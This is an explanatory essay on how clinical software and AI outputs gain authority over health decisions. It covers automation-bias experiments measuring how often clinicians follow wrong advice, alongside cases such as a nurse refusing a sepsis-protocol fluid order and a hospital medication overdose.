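# Algorithmic authority in health decisions: when automated instructions override patients, families and clinicians

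## What does it mean for a machine to have authority over a health decision?

An automated output has algorithmic authority when people treat it as settling what to believe or do, without checking it. In health care, the output may be an alert in a patient's electronic record, an insulin dose, a place in the emergency department queue, or a chatbot's reply to a question about chest pain. The software may use a few fixed rules (such as warning when a patient is allergic to a prescribed drug), a statistical model that estimates a risk from thousands of past records, or a large language model, which generates text. Hospitals class much of this software as clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient.

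People usually keep the formal right to disagree with a machine. A doctor or nurse can override its output, which means deciding to act against it, and a patient can ignore an app. Deferring means adopting the system's judgement in place of one's own. A machine's authority can be seen in whether people even consider overriding it, and in the effort or risk they face if they do.

### Accuracy, belief and power

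A machine can be accurate, people can believe it, and it can have the power to determine what happens next, but any one of these can be true without the others.

A machine may be accurate without being believed, as a trial on Copenhagen's emergency line suggests. Dispatchers there must quickly recognise a cardiac arrest from what a caller tells them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a neural network (a model that learns patterns from examples) that researchers trained on recorded calls. On those recordings, it detected more arrests than the dispatchers had, and sooner. In a randomised trial, it then analysed live calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a possible arrest. Dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who did not. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt suspects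 poor training, a lack of trust and the tool's lack of explanations. Hildt adds that its false alarms could have diverted ambulances from other patients.

A more familiar case is a machine that people trust even though it is inaccurate. For example, a household may completely trust a blood-pressure monitor that always reads high because its cuff is too small.

An automated system can also direct clinicians who don't trust it. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, says colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts a central monitoring team sends them. Mitchell estimates that about half are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams. That may well be true of treatment, but the alerts still determine which patient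 a nurse goes to next.

### One number, three kinds of system

An advisory system offers information or options and leaves the choice to a person. A risk score in a patient's chart is the everyday example. A directive system names one action, and its makers or owners set it up to be followed: the defibrillator on a station wall has a recorded voice that tells a bystander to attach the pads, stand clear and press the button. An autonomous system carries out the action itself unless someone intervenes, like an insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose while its wearer sleeps. (Engineers use finer scales, with many steps between advice and action.)

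These labels depend more on how the software is used than on the software itself. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and estimates a risk of 0.8 for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the model is well calibrated, about eight in ten patients with that score have sepsis or will develop it. The score is advice if it is only displayed in the chart. If the hospital adds a rule that every patient above 0.6 gets intravenous fluids at once, the same score becomes a directive, even though the model hasn't changed. If the software is also allowed to order the fluids or move the patient up the queue by itself, the system is autonomous.

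Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described to Scientific American how quickly an AI alert can become an instruction. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, which triggered a protocol. The charge nurse told Hart to start fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and Hart warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. This is Hart's account. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

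The score estimates the probability of sepsis, but the decision to give fluids also depends on their benefit and harm. Let *p* be the probability of sepsis, *B* the benefit of fluids to a patient who has it, and *H* the harm fluids do to this patient whether or not sepsis is present. Fluids are worth giving when *p* × *B* is greater than *H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/*B*. With invented values of *B* = 10 and *H* = 1 for an ordinary patient, the threshold is 0.1, and a score of 0.8 clears it. If failing kidneys raise *H* to 12, the threshold becomes 1.2, which no probability can reach. So the alert on Hart's patient could have been accurate and the order still wrong. A protocol with one cut-off relies on somebody's estimate of *H* for a typical patient.

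Advice also tends to work as an order when a clinician must act on it quickly. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, separates recommendations from directives. A ranked list of treatment options for a doctor to consider counts as a recommendation, but software falls outside that category if it issues a specific directive or if its maker intends it to replace the doctor's judgement. The FDA does not plan to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It still oversees software with the same function that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because it reasons that a clinician who must act urgently has too little time to examine the basis of a recommendation.

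### Where the terms come from

The phrase "algorithmic authority" goes back to a 2009 blog post by the internet writer Clay Shirky, which P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* excerpts at length. Shirky was writing about Google's search ranking and Wikipedia, not hospitals. He wanted to explain why people treated an unsupervised process as authoritative when no human vouched for the result by saying "Trust this because you trust me."

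Shirky describes three stages by which a process gains authority. First, it combines material from many unvetted sources and publishes the result without a manager's approval. At this stage it is only a tool. Second, people come to trust it because it gives good results. Third, they notice that everyone around them trusts it too, and the group begins to treat looking something up there as answering the question. *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, a legal blog's response to Shirky's post, quotes the line most relevant here, that an authoritative source is one "you and other members of your reference group trust together".

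That last stage applies rather well to a hospital ward. A sepsis score that one nurse privately finds useful is a tool. Once the whole unit relies on it, a colleague, a manager or perhaps a lawyer will accept "the score was low" as an answer, and a nurse who acts on a hunch against the score has to explain why. Accuracy helps a tool gain this authority, but the authority comes from the group.

Shirky's version concerned what people believe. Lustig (2022), in *Algorithmic Authority*, a study of Bitcoin users, extended it to what people do, defining it as the legitimate power of algorithms to direct human action and to affect which information counts as true. "Legitimate" comes from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom authority was leadership that people accept as rightful, without coercion. This fits medicine imperfectly, since a nurse under a mandatory protocol obeys partly because the employer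 requires it. Even Lustig's Bitcoin enthusiasts, who preferred algorithms to banks, saw a need for human judgement. Lustig, Pine and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithmic Authority*, the outline of a conference panel, applied the idea to health care, drawing on Kathleen Pine's research on how electronic records constrain nurses' discretion. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, applies the phrase to diagnostic AI, arguing that the design of such software already works as unofficial medical regulation.

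Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in work with NASA on cockpit automation. With colleagues, they defined it as using automated cues in place of vigilant searching and thinking, and tested it on professional pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and it may be due more to other differences between the pilots than to accountability. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared.

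In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which an automated aid prevented many ordinary errors but introduced others that were rare without it. Eighty students flew a simple simulator in which 100 events called for a response. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid sometimes erred but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of them, against 0.2 for students without it. On six other events the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it about four times in six. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 89 against 84. The participants were not pilots, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, found a closely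 related lapse, complacency, in both experts and novices.

### Errors of commission and omission

The simulator's two traps correspond to the two errors that automation bias produces. An error of commission is taking a wrong action because the system recommended it. Electrocardiograph machines trace the heart's electrical activity and print an interpretation. *Black Box Warning* recounts a study in which clinicians accepted incorrect printed diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Some patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

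An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a junior doctor admitting a patient enters the usual medicines into the prescribing system, including one that is dangerous for this patient. The software would normally warn about it, but no warning appears, and the doctor signs. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, staged this situation with medical students and an ordinary rule-style alert system, with no patients at risk. They also staged a false alert against a safe medicine, and many students then left out a drug the patient needed. That counts as an error of commission because the distinction depends on whether the system prompted the person, not on whether the person did something.

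A screen that reads "normal" falls awkwardly between the two because it is advice to do nothing. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are most ready to stop looking in this case.

Individual carelessness does not explain all of this. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita look for the causes of automation bias in the technical design and the organisation as well as in the user. Hart's charge nurse, for example, was following a protocol that somebody else had written.

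### Who knows what

The patient knows how the symptom feels, what changed since yesterday, and which outcomes would make a hard treatment worthwhile. The family knows what is normal for this person, for instance that a father now answering in single words is usually talkative. A relative may also be the surrogate who decides when the patient cannot. Nurses spend the most time at the bedside and see small changes from hour to hour. The doctor may be there for only a few minutes but knows which diseases could explain the symptoms and the risks of each treatment.

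The hospital knows where it set the alert threshold and can find out how often staff ignore the alerts, which the nurse on shift usually can't. An insurer sees claims from many hospitals and knows what it will pay for, but has typically never met the patient. The manufacturer knows whose records trained the model and where it performed poorly in testing. The FDA recommends that makers of decision-support software describe their data and validation in plain language, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. Without that description, a doctor cannot tell whether a patient resembles those in the training data.

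Software that reads a patient's record receives only what somebody typed in or a sensor measured. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Scientific American two examples of what the record leaves out: "How are they answering questions? How are they walking?" A clinician notices both within seconds of entering the room but may never write them down. If a nurse does chart that a patient "looks grey", the note can reach the software an hour after the nurse noticed.

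Sensors fill only some of these gaps. In 2023 UC Davis Health in California tried the BioButton, a chest-worn device that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Managers told nurses on a cancer unit that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the device measured. She said that by the time heart rate and breathing change, the patient is close to dying. The hospital ran the device alongside its existing monitors and dropped it because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

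This does not make the bedside view better in general. The record holds months of laboratory results that ward staff have no time to reread, but software can check them for every patient at any hour. Copenhagen's dispatchers heard the callers directly, yet the network recognised more cardiac arrests from a transcript.

### Following a wrong machine, overriding a right one

People can therefore err by following a machine that is wrong or by overriding one that is right, and we can learn little about one error from evidence about the other. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarises the best-known psychological findings on both tendencies: Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgement, while Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that under some conditions people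 prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. Aiersilan notes that a court could hold a physician liable either for relying on a wrong recommendation or for failing to use an accurate tool that was available.

The person at the bedside does not know at the time whether the mistake would be to follow the instruction or to override it. The two mistakes are also not equally visible afterwards. A nurse who correctly refuses a bad order can point to the error, but when a dispatcher disregards a correct alert, the missed cardiac arrest looks just like those dispatchers missed before the tool existed. Anyone judging such a system has to count both the patients harmed by deference and those harmed by overrides, because making a tool easier to ignore will tend to shrink the first group and enlarge the second.

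## How often do clinicians follow a machine that is wrong?

When a doctor signs a wrong diagnosis that a machine suggested, the doctor may have deferred to the machine or may have already had the same wrong idea. Medical records rarely show which. To distinguish the two, researchers have a clinician read a case and commit to an answer alone, then show the machine's advice and let the clinician keep or change that answer. The advice is wrong for some of the cases, usually because the researchers planted the errors, and the clinician doesn't know whether it is correct.

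Cases where clinician and machine were both right, or both wrong, reveal little about deference. If the clinician was wrong and the machine right, the clinician ought to switch, and the adoption rate is the share of such cases in which clinicians do. If the clinician was right and the machine wrong, the clinician ought to stand firm, and the resistance rate is the share of such cases in which clinicians do that. (Research papers often call the two rates "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance".)

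An ideal user would score 100% on both adoption and resistance. A high score on either one alone doesn't show good judgment, because a clinician who always copied the machine would score 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

### Working out the two rates

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran this experiment with 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The advice came from CORA, which the researchers built. It searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, passes the most relevant extracts to a large language model (here Llama-4 Scout), and displays the model's answer beside the extracts it cites. CORA's wrong answers were all the model's own mistakes, as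 the researchers planted none.

The physicians' first answer was wrong in 215 decisions. CORA had the right answer in 171 of these, and the physicians switched to it in 110, an adoption rate of 64.3% (110/171). In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these, a resistance rate of 64.6% (31/48), and gave up the right answer in the other 17, or about one in three.

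Their overall accuracy still rose, from 70.8% to 82.6%. This is possible because the two situations were not equally common. Let *m* be the share of decisions in which only the machine is right, and *c* the share in which only the clinician is right. Then, roughly,

gain in accuracy = (*m* × adoption rate) − (*c* × (1 − resistance rate)).

In 219 of the 736 decisions, only one of the two was right. CORA was right in 171 of these (*m* = 23.2%) and the physician in 48 (*c* = 6.5%), so deferring to CORA was a reasonable habit. Switching to right answers raised accuracy by 14.9 percentage points, and switching away from them under wrong advice lowered it by 2.3. Physicians also dropped a right answer six times when CORA agreed with it, which lowered accuracy by another 0.8 points and brings the gain to the observed 11.8.

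The formula also shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of how often clinicians defer to a machine that is wrong. If the machine errs rarely enough, *c* is tiny, and average accuracy will rise even if clinicians defer to every error.

### When the machine shows its sources

Developers make language models cite sources partly so that people can catch mistakes. Before giving a final answer, each physician in this experiment read the extracts CORA had cited and judged whether each contained enough information to support CORA's answer. The researchers told them to make this judgment regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct.

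When CORA was right, physicians who had been wrong switched to its answer in 93 of 121 decisions (76.9%) if they thought at least one cited extract supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did.

When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought an extract supported it. No extract can establish a wrong answer, but it can be about the right disease and the right drug, and that seems to have been enough to persuade physicians. The researchers had hidden the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so a famous title could not have caused the effect.

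The numbers are small, although the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. A harder problem is that the experiment did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already half persuaded may have rated them more generously. The experiment shows that physicians gave way more often when they thought the citations supported the answer, but not how much of this was caused by the perceived support. Chanda and colleagues point to other studies in which the display itself had an effect. In one, citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. In another, heatmaps (coloured overlays on a scan) made radiologists quicker to defer to both right and wrong diagnoses.

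An older and much larger experiment tested AI explanations directly. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. HealthDay (2023) reported that each clinician had nine cases, two of them without AI to establish a baseline.

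*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. Accuracy fell 11.3 points with a systematically biased model, and explanations did not undo the loss. Sarah Jabbour, quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, concluded that better explanation tools would still take a lot of work.

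In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests why such explanations disappoint. Most are calculated by a separate method after the model has made its prediction, and they only approximate how the model reached it. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A doctor who finds an explanation convincing may trust the prediction more without being any better at telling whether it is correct.

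### Does experience or training protect people?

In the best-known experiment on the effect of clinicians' experience, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps determine the patient's next steps. The researchers made up category suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the supposed AI seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

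| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers did better than the others but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. There were only five such readers, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

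Readers had a suggestion for every mammogram, so there are no unaided answers to compare with and no way to calculate a resistance rate. The gap between 80% with good advice and 20% with bad advice therefore doesn't show how far bad advice lowered readers' performance. The figures in the middle column already include the help that a correct suggestion gives, and some of the gap may exist because the 12 mammograms with bad advice happened to be harder.

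Two other studies found that experience gave fuller protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 after seeing the false alarm. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, misleading output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, held steady.

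The evidence for training clinicians in how AI works is less encouraging than the evidence for experience with the task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available alongside the usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

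Physicians given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. Only half the cases in the flawed set contained errors, so these averages probably understate how much the errors lowered performance on those cases.

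Participants in this trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial can't show that the course was useless. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken it and that untrained physicians might have done even worse.

A follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained physicians used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who also saw cues about how far to trust each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, which suggests that training had left the second group with room to improve.

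### Clinicians who hardly moved

In other experiments, clinicians gave the machine's advice very little weight. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues showed 24 skin-lesion images to 223 dermatologists, mostly members of the German professional association, between June and September 2023. The dermatologists rated each image on a slider from "definitely benign" (0) to "definitely malign" (100), saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. The researchers simulated the AI, told participants that it was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five images.

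The dermatologists adopted correct advice in 139 of the 1,384 decisions where they had initially been wrong, or 10%. They resisted incorrect advice in 487 of the 569 decisions where they had initially been right, or 85.6%. Because they rarely changed their answers, average accuracy improved by only about one percentage point.

These dermatologists gave up 14% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but only 10% of their wrong answers when it was right, so the 85.6% is weak evidence of good judgement. The scoring partly explains the difference. A rating counted as correct at 61 or above for a malignant lesion and at 40 or below for a benign one, so ratings in between were always incorrect. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 on a melanoma after bad advice lost a right answer, while one who moved much further, from 20 to 55, after good advice was still marked wrong. On a finer measure,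 how far they moved the slider, the dermatologists leaned slightly more towards correct advice than incorrect advice.

The rate also depends on the denominator. The dermatologists gave up a correct answer after wrong advice from the AI 82 times. That is 14.4% of the decisions in which they had been right and the AI wrong, 7.4% of all 1,115 decisions with wrong advice, and 1.5% of all 5,352 decisions in the study. A paper could accurately report any of these as the rate at which doctors followed a machine that was wrong.

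This makes the low figure from pathology hard to compare with the others. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They report that inaccurate advice overturned correct first assessments at a rate of about 7%, and that earlier studies in other specialties had found rates between 6% and 11%. Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people sometimes give a different number when they repeat an estimate two weeks later.

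A low rate of outright reversals can also hide a good deal of influence. Researchers often measure influence on numerical estimates by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a pathologist gives to the AI's advice ranges from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). If the pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's number counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Most of these experts settled somewhere near the middle of the two estimates, and whether that turned a right answer into a wrong one depended on how inaccurate the advice was.

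At the other extreme, participants in the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) accepted half of the wrong recommendations they were shown (374 of 748). The study used a paid online panel to recruit 59 self-identified registered nurses and nine self-identified physicians. Each judged 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation that GPT-4 had drafted and a physician had reviewed. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

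Participants accepted about five in six of the correct recommendations, so they were not choosing at random. They also rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. They evidently had some sense that something was off, but often accepted the wrong advice anyway. This continued even though they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and won or lost points accordingly.

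The 50% acceptance rate doesn't show how well participants resisted the machine's errors, because the study did not ask for their unaided answers. Some who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it on their own. Many nurses don't usually make diagnoses, and the study did not set out to test how well they could do so alone.

### Why the results differ so much

No single figure covers how often clinicians defer in these studies. Adoption alone ranges from 10% among Küper's dermatologists to 64% among Chanda's physicians. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, an earlier study of dermatologists classifying melanoma images, participants switched 46% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

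Expertise in the particular task explains some of the variation. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a survey in which 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their rate of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the tool was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with its diagnosis. Küper's dermatologists assessed similar images with a similar fictitious tool and mostly ignored it. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the 10% isn't limited to doctors whose initial diagnosis was correct. General practitioners who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting the wrong advice. Among Küper's dermatologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong.

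How easily a person can check the output probably matters as much. Sánchez argues that when software marks a suspicious spot on an image, the doctor can look at the spot. Checking a diagnosis that a chatbot gives in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both the mammogram experiment, in which the supposed AI named a category for the whole examination, and the citation result. Physicians in Chanda's study resisted wrong advice very well when the source failed their check, but less well when an inadequate source passed it.

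When an AI misses a finding, it gives the clinician no mark to check. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists fixated less often and looked for less time when the AI had wrongly left a case unmarked, which may partly explain these errors of omission.

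The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. Rosbach's pathologists did half of their estimates under time pressure. Bad advice overturned correct estimates no more often under pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts gave the AI's number more weight. Outside medicine, some earlier studies found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. In the nurse study, half the participants had 45 seconds per case and half had no limit, and the two groups accepted almost identical shares of wrong advice, 50.5% and 49.5%. The groups also saw different cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit.

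Some of this behaviour may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. People take advice when they are unsure, and a doctor who trusts a senior colleague's wrong opinion makes the same kind of mistake.

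### From the experiment to the ward

Most of these experiments contain far more bad advice than a hospital would tolerate. By the counts above, CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight. The planted errors made up 21% of the advice in Küper's study, 30% in Dratsch's test set and half or more in the ChatGPT trials and the nurse study. Researchers include this many errors because, if the machine erred once in a hundred cases, they would need thousands of cases to observe a few dozen errors. Frequent errors exaggerate the total damage. But they may also put participants on their guard, in which case clinicians using a normally reliable tool would resist its rare errors less than participants did.

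Studies that use invented tools have a similar problem, because the researcher decides how wrong each incorrect recommendation is. Blatant errors are easier to reject than subtle ones, so the resistance rate depends partly on that choice. Chanda's experiment avoids this problem by using errors that a real model made, but that left only 48 decisions in which to observe resistance.

The decisions in these studies did not affect any patients. Participants may take less care when nobody can come to harm, or more care because they know researchers are studying them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat a test or wait an hour. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive care clinicians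 often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part or put off the decision. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" can't record these partial or delayed decisions.

Some evidence from ordinary practice suggests that clinicians also defer to machines outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* reports that in the study of wrong electrocardiogram printouts mentioned earlier, clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases and treated 10% of patients unnecessarily. The printouts came from conventional software. Clinicians did not accept the error in the other three-quarters of cases, which is better than most groups did in the mammogram experiment.

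Finally, the AI in these studies is weaker than what clinicians could use in late 2026. Jabbour's participants saw AI from 2022 or earlier, and the first Pakistani trial used GPT-4o. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because a clinic can run it on its own computers and keep patient data there, but it was not the best model they tested. With the same search system, GPT-5 correctly answered 80.5% of open-ended questions from recent case reports, while Llama 4 correctly answered 62.2%. Even ChatGPT-5.1, used in the 2026 follow-up trial, now has stronger successors.

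A better model gives wrong advice less often, but it is harder to predict whether clinicians will resist the remaining errors as well as they did in 2026. Those errors may be the plausible ones, and a doctor who has seen a tool be right several hundred times has little reason to examine its next answer closely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stronger model is wrong in 2% of decisions where the clinician is right, and that resistance falls to 30%. Clinicians would then give up 1.4 right answers per hundred decisions, compared with 2.3 in Chanda's experiment. Fewer patients would get a wrong diagnosis, but doctors would be much less likely to reject the model's advice when it was wrong.

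Researchers usually report average accuracy, which would conceal that change. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. They want evaluations to report results separately for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong.

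## How does a hospital alert or an insurer's prediction become an order?

Participants in most of those experiments could reject the machine's advice by ticking a different box, but staff on a ward may have to refuse a colleague's instruction, depart from a written protocol and explain why afterwards. They may carry out a recommendation they don't believe, because their employer has made every other course harder. Teaching them to trust the machine less would not prevent this, even though it looks like automation bias to an observer.

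### From a score to an instruction

In a typical sepsis alert system, a model turns the patient's record into a score, and staff receive an alert when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the hospital. A protocol sets the action staff should take in response. In the case of Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman with failing kidneys, the charge nurse followed the protocol and told him to put the patient in a room, take her vital signs and start the fluids. According to Scientific American, the sepsis flag had appeared while Hart was still listening to the ambulance crew's report, before he had examined her.

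Each step loses information. If the threshold is 0.6, scores of 0.61 and 0.95 produce the same alert. The protocol covers only what its writers provided for, which may not include a dialysis catheter. "Start fluids" contains no probability, so Hart had no estimate to dispute, only a senior colleague's order. The developer had estimated a risk, the hospital had written a rule for typical patients, and the charge nurse had applied it, but none of them had decided that this particular woman should have fluids. The hospital replied that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff. That may describe the software accurately, but the charge nurse was enforcing a rule that the software had triggered.

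US hospitals have their own reasons to write such rules. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, scores hospitals on a sepsis measure called SEP-1. To meet it, hospitals generally have to give patients with very low blood pressure 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or 1.8 litres for someone weighing 60 kg. They can give less if a physician or another prescriber records a reason, such as kidney failure. A bedside nurse cannot use that exception alone. Hart could refuse to hang the bag, but a doctor had to replace the order, and the doctor intervened only after happening to overhear the argument.

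Complying would have had no immediate consequences for Hart. Refusing meant contradicting the charge nurse in a department where he was only helping out, and according to the article, his objection came across as defiance, although he had a clinical reason for it. When Melissa Beebe and other nurses at UC Davis merely asked how quickly they would have to respond to the BioButton's alerts, she felt that managers saw them as resistant to technology. Her union's contract at least allowed her to request a formal discussion, a right that many nurses don't have.

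### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a patient an overdose after dismissing warnings from the order-entry software and then relying on a barcode scan that matched the same order. The software used fixed rules and a robot dispensed the drug, but no AI was involved. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the event in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

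The patient was a 16-year-old boy with a rare immune disorder, in hospital for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. Each tablet contains 160 mg of the ingredient doctors use to calculate the dose. He weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy called for dosing by weight in children under 40 kg. The resident, a doctor in training, ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the software calculated as 193 mg. No tablet of that size existed, and a second policy stopped pharmacists from rounding a dose by more than 5% on their own, so the pharmacist asked the resident to re-enter the order as 160 mg.

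The resident typed "160". The unit on the screen was still milligrams per kilogram, so the software calculated:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets, rounded to 38½.

The software displayed an overdose warning, but the resident clicked past it, and so did the pharmacist who approved the order. Wachter reports that UCSF's pharmacists got alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month, and that the warning for a 39-fold overdose looked much like the warning for a trivial one. Because the order was valid, the robot then picked and packed the tablets. A technician counting them out by hand might well have stopped.

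The nurse who received the packets normally worked in intensive care and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward. She thought the number was strange, but the boy had a rare disease, unusual doses are common in a teaching hospital, and she was reluctant to bother busy colleagues with what might be a foolish question. She scanned the barcode, and the system showed the dose as correct. The boy swallowed all the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

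"Correct" meant only that the packets matched the order. A barcode check can catch the wrong drug, the wrong patient or a miscounted dose, but it doesn't test whether the order itself is right. The scan therefore couldn't settle the nurse's question, which was whether anyone should take 38½ tablets.
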